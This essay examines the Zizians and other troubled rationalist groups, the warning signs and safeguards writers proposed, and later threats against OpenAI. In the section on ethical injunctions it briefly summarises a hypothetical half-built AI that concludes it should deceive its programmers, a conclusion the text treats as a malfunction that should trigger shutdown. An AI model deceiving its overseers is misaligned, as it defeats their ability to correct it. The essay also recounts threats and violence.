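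In November 2019, LaSota, Borhanian, Leatham and Danielson took the quarrel to a CFAR alumni reunion at a retreat center in Sonoma County. They wore masks, blocked the exits and handed out flyers. According to WHYY's *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence*, they said they were protesting sexual misconduct in the rationalist group. Danielson, who had hoped to give talks there on psychology and on building motor homes, describes the protest as "peaceful but annoying". Some of the people it was aimed at were frightened. One commenter recalled that the group had emailed more than a hundred of them that day, twice using the phrase "If you do not want to die".

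A group of children was also at the site, for a separate event. Police responding to a 911 call mistakenly believed that the protesters were armed and brought in a SWAT team and an armored vehicle. At one point they mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet. The four accused CFAR employees of "swatting" them, or making a false report to provoke an armed response. A commenter who thought CFAR's fears were reasonable believed that the retreat center's own staff had made the call. The protesters also alleged that officers used excessive force, denied them medication in jail and mocked them for being transgender. A court dismissed their lawsuit.

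Mojave then published an anonymous warning site. The quarrel had involved four people, but the site publicly labeled anyone close to them. Danielson calls the site a smear and complains that reporters have repeated its claims as fact.

### On Lind's land

By then the group was moving from boats to vehicles. Danielson had shut down the fleet in 2019 to design motor homes. They had known Lind, a former tugboat captain, since 2017 and thought of him as a friend and something of a mentor. In *Who Are the Zizians?*, Pelisek (2025) recounts how Lind described his new tenants to a friend just before the 2020 pandemic lockdown. The friend had heard that they walked around naked and in gas masks, but Lind said, "These are friends of mine."

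Danielson spent 2020 and 2021 living with LaSota, Borhanian and Leatham. Danielson largely withdrew from the internet, did little except work on their vehicle and their own mind, and developed a stutter so bad that they struggled to speak for a time. Danielson blames the police and the way rationalists treated them after the protest for this.

They also received death threats, and say that Michelle Zajko later admitted to sending the most frightening one. They allege that Zajko had posted on LaSota's blog under false identities and encouraged one of her critics to fear her. If that is true, some of the hostility that led the group to isolate itself came from someone who later became one of LaSota's closest companions. The allegation rests on Danielson's word and is not part of the charges against Zajko.

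### Who joined, and why leaving was hard

Brennan found that most members of dysfunctional rationalist groups were in precarious positions. Many were mentally ill, traumatized, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep in the Bay Area. Transgender people were especially likely to end up in such groups, because their families often cut them off and they can struggle to find friends who accept them. One of Brennan's interviewees thought the early rationalist community had done more for struggling newcomers, and that its members then "pulled the ladder up behind them". Brennan wasn't sure, and still sees the community giving a lot of support, though it also fails many people.

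A CFAR employee said that LaSota sought out isolated and vulnerable trans women. This may overstate how deliberate she was, since CFAR was her opponent by then and Danielson remembers the group as friends. But LaSota also wrote that trans women had a unique aptitude for AI safety research, which would be flattering to hear, especially from someone who could also offer company and a place to live.

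Whatever drew people in also made it hard to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organization depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. She used the term BATNA, which negotiators use for the best option you have if you walk away from a deal. A person with savings and a spare room at their parents' house has a good BATNA, but someone whose housemates are their only friends and whose family has rejected them may be choosing between the group and homelessness, which also gives them a strong motive to find the group's ideas convincing.

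Danielson's own departure shows how hard leaving could be. In March 2022, after a mental collapse and a falling-out, they left LaSota a note, walked away and became homeless. Some people thought Danielson was dead. SFist's *Zizian Group Member Arrested in Sonoma Protest Confirmed Alive, Estranged From Group* (2025) cited their father's confirmation that they were alive, and compared the disappearance to LaSota's staged drowning. Danielson denies faking anything, and says they took precautions for years because of the death threats.

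Ophelia Bauckholt had far more to fall back on, with a mathematics degree and a trader's salary. She became interested in the rationalist community after a CFAR event in 2019. In a post that Read quotes, the blogger Jessica Taylor remembered her as "somewhat of a Ziz fan". In 2023 she reportedly quit her job, which put her visa extension at risk, and that fall she cut off her friends. Before the trip to Vermont, she and Youngblut were staying in separate rentals in North Carolina.

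It is unclear how much anyone pressed her to do this. Poverty can't have drawn her in, but by the end of 2023 she had given up her salary, her friends and some of her security in the country. People who were doing well before they joined a group can still become dependent on it.

### Danielson's account

When Brennan wrote in August 2025 that the Zizians had no former members, Danielson had left more than three years earlier but had not told their story publicly. They told it in April 2026, in an interview that supplied most of a *Rolling Stone* article and in a post on LessWrong. In replies to comments on the post, Danielson also disputed reports, which Read repeated, that they were at Lind's property when the group attacked him in 2022. Danielson says they were on the other side of the country, that they have records to prove it, and that the Vallejo police have confirmed they were not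 there.

Danielson insists that nothing was a cult while they were present. They remember friends who discussed strange ideas, shared some jargon and helped each other build motor homes, much like other groups of intellectuals. A reporter's newsletter, iosphere (2025), calls the Zizians "a disunited group of radical vegans". But the same post describes people who lived together and distrusted nearly everyone else, one of whom could leave only by becoming homeless. Even if nobody was giving orders, that is close to a high-demand group, which claims most of its members' time, loyalty and social life.

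The most useful part of the post describes how Danielson changed their mind. They settled in a small town and at first hid their extreme distrust of anyone who wasn't vegan. Neighbors who ate meat kept being kind in ways Danielson could not explain as selfishness, so Danielson had to rethink their whole view of people. Long conversations with a new friend and some reading helped. Danielson also found work in the trades, and so no longer depended on anyone who shared the theory.

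### Did shutting the group out make it worse?

Danielson's recovery is the best evidence that exclusion did harm. Danielson writes that LaSota, though cynical about people, still looked for ways to cooperate with them until the 2019 protest. If kind outsiders could change Danielson's mind, they might have changed LaSota's too, but she had fewer chances to meet any after 2019.

But the dates suggest exclusion was not the main cause. LaSota had predicted in 2016 that she would soon stop trusting other people's judgment of her. The alleged threat on the water, the sleep experiments and Pasek's death all came before the protest and the public warning. Years of conversations with CFAR's staff had not talked her out of any of it. CFAR also had a duty to the other people at its workshops, some of them young and lonely, and she was recommending a form of sleep deprivation.

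CFAR was right to stop inviting LaSota, and probably should have done it sooner. The armed police response and the public label are harder to defend as protection, because they also affected people around her who might still have been persuaded to leave. Her friends can still come back if only she is barred from events, but a warning about "Zizians" makes them all look dangerous.

Danielson faced that problem on returning. A LessWrong moderator left Danielson's post up but barred them from posting again except to give concrete details about the case. The moderator thought people would be afraid to discuss it, and admitted to a fear of being murdered in bed because of the exchange. One reader replied that a community also needs to know how to let people back in. The moderator's caution is understandable after six deaths, and outsiders cannot yet check much of what Danielson says. But anyone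 still close to the group who read the exchange would have learned that Danielson had left before the first killing and still was not welcomed back.

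## Warning signs and safeguards proposed by rationalist and EA writers

Rationalists have written a good deal about how to prevent another group like the Zizians. Brennan's August 2025 article is the most systematic of these efforts, because it compares the Zizians with other groups from the same community, including one that turned out well. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to rationalist-adjacent groups and spoke to people who remembered the community's early days. Some interviewees were Brennan's exes or former clients, and one was the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Because of these relationships, people probably told Brennan things they would not have told a stranger, but Brennan also had friendships to protect.

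### Groups that went wrong and one that didn't

Leverage Research was an independent organization whose staff tried to work out a complete theory of the mind. They diagrammed how a person's beliefs and goals fit together and held "debugging" sessions that could last hours. Some came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but over time many began to take the occult seriously. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals. Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person, and said the trainers often suffered as badly as the people they trained.

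Black Lotus was a Burning Man camp that borrowed ideas from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Its leader, Brent Dill, taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. One interviewee thought this cynicism did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took them so long to trust anyone again.

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, took in people who were vulnerable in similar ways. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. In the morning, he would tell himself that the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed. He now works as a programmer and gives to AI safety and global health charities.

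Brennan asked people what they had done all day. People in the healthier groups had learned to drive, found a first programming job or helped someone immigrate. Those in the troubled groups had spent up to ten hours at a time on questions such as whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let their comrades down. Brennan concludes that groups do well when their work can be tested against the outside world, and badly when they are absorbed in long, tense talk about their own psychology. The same contrast appeared within groups. Leverage's cryptocurrency team was more functional than its debugging teams, and a Black Lotus member stuck in a dead-end job discovered that he was good at running a construction crew.

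The Zizians fit this pattern imperfectly. They had many theories about each other's minds, but they also took a tugboat to sea, which was a demanding external test. One of Brennan's interviewees doubted that they fit the pattern at all, though Brennan leans toward thinking they did. Perhaps a failing practical project drives people inward. If so, the long conversations would be a symptom and still a useful warning sign, but stopping them would do little to fix the underlying problem.

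Brennan's study can suggest warning signs, but it can't be used to estimate how often groups with long psychology sessions end badly. Brennan conducted only ten interviews, relied on people's memories, mostly chose groups already known to have gone wrong, and had few healthy ones for comparison.

### Outside friends, housing and work

To prevent dependence, Brennan recommends that people have friends who aren't rationalists, keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and be wary of joining a high-demand group if they have nowhere else to go. Leverage provided many of its researchers with meals and transportation and handled their mail, and some felt helpless after they left.

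This advice applied to the boats and to Lind's lot, where people shared a home, a social life and a cause with the same few friends. But people who can barely pay rent often can't afford to keep their housing separate, and the offer of a cheap room could have helped them more than the advice. A strict rule would also have counted against Benton House, which combined housing with a mission.

Bauckholt had a career and outside friends but gave them up, and in a case like that the warning sign is the change. Several interviewees told Brennan that the main sign someone had become a Zizian was a few months' absence from the internet, followed by a news story saying the police wanted them for murder. The news story comes late, and the absence alone is common, since people also go quiet when they are depressed or busy. But a friend who calls to ask what is going on loses very little if the worry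 turns out to be wrong.

Brennan also asks friends to stay in touch with people in troubled groups, without attacking the group or making its members defend it. Leverage's staff went to fewer rationalist parties partly because they were tired of justifying their employer. Danielson's change of heart among kind neighbors supports this advice. But friends can't always follow it, because the Zizians often broke off contact. Staying in touch is also too much to ask of anyone the group had threatened.

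### Distrusting long arguments

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and Leverage staff, told Brennan that rationalists often decide mainstream thinking is bad and try to work things out themselves. She said some can't do this well, while others look for a better authority: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

Brennan recommends testing beliefs against reality and trusting an argument less the longer and more abstract it gets, especially if its conclusion permits harm or makes one thing so important that nothing else matters. If an argument needs ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a 35% chance of being sound. The Zizians reasoned from a puzzle about blackmail to the conclusion that they should never surrender to anyone, and several of their steps were much less than 90%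 likely to be right. Any member could have noticed this, but outsiders had little chance of pressing the point once the group had stopped listening to them.

Discounting long arguments that end in something of overwhelming importance would also mean discounting the case for worrying about AI. Brennan credits rationalists with being early and right about AI and about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. It seems best to apply the discount mainly to conclusions that involve hurting people, since someone who wears a mask for a bad reason loses almost nothing.

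### Ethical injunctions

Brennan suggests that rationalists talk more about ethical injunctions against acts such as murder. These are rules that hold even when an argument for breaking them seems good. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), which imagines a half-built AI whose goals may contain errors. If the AI ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers, that conclusion is probably a malfunction. The programmers would want it to shut down automatically, because any further deliberation would rely on the same faulty goals.

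Yudkowsky then applies this to people. He argues that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it seems right, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake. People run on "corrupted hardware", he says, so a noble case for a crime is often a sign of corrupted judgment. Some acts are also "black-swan bets", which may succeed for a while until an unforeseen disaster wipes out the gains. He doubts that a rational person could solve this by allowing for both problems and redoing the calculation, because the second calculation may be as corrupt as the first, and the moment of temptation is the worst time to check whether you are smarter than your ethics.

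An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that murder is right in one of every 10,000 situations where someone considers it, and that people judge these situations correctly 99% of the time. In a million situations, they will approve 99 murders correctly and 9,999 wrongly. Even with such accurate judgment, about 99% of decisions to kill will be mistaken.

Yudkowsky stopped short of saying that an injunction should bind in every possible case. He discussed Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's wartime nuclear program. The watchman had caught them aboard but let them be because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo, and they did not warn him. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn the sabotage, although it is uncomfortably close to what he forbids.

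The rule applied almost perfectly to Lind, who had housed the group. The essay had been online for fourteen years when, prosecutors allege, his tenants tried to kill him, so publishing the rule was not enough. People who see nearly everyone as complicit in mass murder may not agree that a landlord is innocent, and debucketing weakened the inhibitions that an injunction relies on. The Zizians already had one absolute rule, against surrender, and seem to have followed it without recalculating, so they needed a different rule.

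An injunction against killing innocent people would almost never forbid a justified act. Broader injunctions would do so more often. A rule against all lawbreaking, for instance, would forbid peaceful civil disobedience.

### Honest expectations about AI safety work

Many people who come to believe that AI could end humanity will never get a job preventing it. Brennan describes them moving between small grants and badly run nonprofits, or trying to fix their own minds because they think depression or procrastination is stopping them from saving the world. Brennan wants the community to be honest with them about their chances of getting such a job and to stop treating a life spent on other things as pointless.

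This might have helped LaSota. *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie, 2025) quotes Salamon telling the *New York Times* that LaSota and her friends arrived "hoping to become one of the main characters in the story". When that failed, they decided to be the main characters anyway. Salamon was on the other side of the quarrel, but LaSota's own writing about steering the world fits the description.

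LaSota did get a blunt assessment, though, at the 2016 workshop. She lacked a life outside AI safety that she could respect, and it is doubtful that anyone could have persuaded her to accept one. Bauckholt and Snyder had technical careers, so disappointment about jobs explains less in their cases. Blunt assessments can also discourage a few people who would have done good work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the broader complaint that the field's habit of working quietly in small circles left a gap that lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals are now filling.

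### The warnings before 2025

People raised the alarm about LaSota. Salamon, who tried to keep her out of the 2018 fellowship, later told a reporter that LaSota had made her physically afraid. Someone who had pushed for LaSota's admission has since written on LessWrong that they cannot detect certain kinds of danger in people and now defer more to others. That lesson is sensible and easy for event organizers to apply. But it still leaves them relying on hunches, because odd clothes, a new name and a homemade theory of psychology would describe many harmless rationalists.

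Mojave's warning site listed the group's "cult tactics", including cutting off support networks, using loaded language and creating a new identity. Cutting off support networks is a good sign to watch for, but a new identity is a poor one in a community with many transgender members, who often change their names and lose touch with their families for reasons unrelated to any group.

A second warning, *A community alert about Ziz*, came in 2023, after the first attack on Lind and the deaths of the Zajkos. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader praised it for separating observation from inference and including details in LaSota's defense, but thought it did not belong in the site's review of the year's posts "unless Ziz gets back in the news". The alert was the better model of the two warnings, because a reader who has heard that a blog is cartoonishly evil, and then finds parts of it reasonable,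 may trust the blog too much.

After the Vermont shooting, *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond* invited LessWrong users to discuss how to prevent more killings. Some rationalists wanted a firmer stand against drugs and self-experimentation. Others proposed watching dangerous groups and looking for missing people. It is unclear whether drugs were to blame. LaSota reportedly wrote that she avoided psychedelics, but the Maryland charges include LSD. Warnings against sleep experiments would have been more relevant.

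The same arithmetic that supports ethical injunctions also limits attempts to spot abusive groups. If five out of 200 close-knit rationalist houses and projects were going to turn abusive, a checklist that caught four of them but also flagged 20% of the healthy ones would flag 43 groups, 39 of them healthy. That error rate is tolerable when deciding about a dinner invitation, but far too high for making a public accusation.

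The community's record on clearer cases was also poor. In 2018, two people accused Dill of abusing them. According to reporting that Read quotes, a CFAR committee that had investigated earlier claims circulated a summary that largely cleared him and praised his "sense of heroic responsibility". CFAR apologized, disbanded the committee and banned him, but only after the case became public and caused an outcry.

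### Does rationalism breed such groups?

Read argues that the rationalist program "effectively generates potential cult subjects". He thinks it takes people who feel inadequate and want friends, and trains them to follow any argument they cannot refute. They lose the ability to dismiss an idea because it "sounds nuts", which is a useful defense against cults. However, much of his evidence is LessWrong's description of the people who would enjoy the site, which is little evidence of what happens to them after they join.

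Brennan had proposed an explanation along those lines in a 2022 blog post. Sociologists use "cultic milieu" for the loose world of people who distrust authority and like knowledge that respectable society rejects. Brennan thinks rationalists have the same type of personality, even though they read economists rather than UFO researchers, which would explain why some of them move on to chakras or demons. Both explanations could be partly right, but they call for different remedies. If Read is right, rationalists should teach people to trust their sense of the absurd, but if newcomers already have the problem when they join, support and a little screening would help more.

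One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists have no more abuse or violence than anyone else and are just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Nobody has counted the cases to settle this. At the US rate of roughly six homicides per 100,000 people a year, an average community of 10,000 would have about six in a decade. Rationalists would probably have fewer because most are educated professionals, but six deaths linked to a single group can't establish the rate among other rationalists.

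Writers disagree even about which groups to count. After a former Leverage employee described hunting for demons in group sessions, Taylor wrote in 2021 that people at MIRI and CFAR had also had psychotic breaks. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander blamed those breaks on a smaller circle around a former head of MIRI, and Taylor disputed his account. Depending on which account is right, the breaks could be evidence against MIRI and CFAR, two of the community's main institutions, or against one more splinter group.

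### Threats against OpenAI and the response

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

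That month a man threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of the attack and say he had written about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, inspired him. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* places the attack in a longer history of violence against people visibly associated with a technology. Neither account traces the attack to the Zizians.

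Before anyone was shot, Stop AI publicized Kirchner's disappearance and alerted the police, as City Journal acknowledged in an otherwise critical piece. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post, describes its author phoning AI companies' security teams to warn them about him. An alleged assault and a stated threat made the decision to act much easier than CFAR's had been in 2018.

Other writers tried to dissuade potential attackers by arguing that violence would backfire. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that frightened executives would speed up their work, cancel outside audits and give governments an excuse to crush the safety movement. These predictions are plausible, but someone who believes they have found an exception can dispute them, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a rule against violence that does not depend on weighing its consequences.

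The organizations mostly pointed to safeguards they already had. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public server in two years. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and banned him after the attack. PauseAI promised to keep moderating its forums and condemning violence. Its separate US organization said it vets volunteers. Agustín Covarrubias, of the AI safety nonprofit Kairos, went a little further in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), saying that preventing radicalization "needs to be an active, ongoing effort". None of them mentioned the Zizians or announced a new safeguard.

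Critics wanted a change of tone instead. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter about AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young people even without a call to violence. PauseAI replies that frightened people need something peaceful to do and would act alone without organized movements. PauseAI has an interest in making this argument, but Brennan's findings on isolation are consistent with it.

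Moreno-Gama had access to such a movement and, if the charges are true, attacked anyway. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there. Stop AI says this happened months before the attack. A forum can hardly give any other answer, but nobody is reported to have contacted him privately to ask why he wanted to know.
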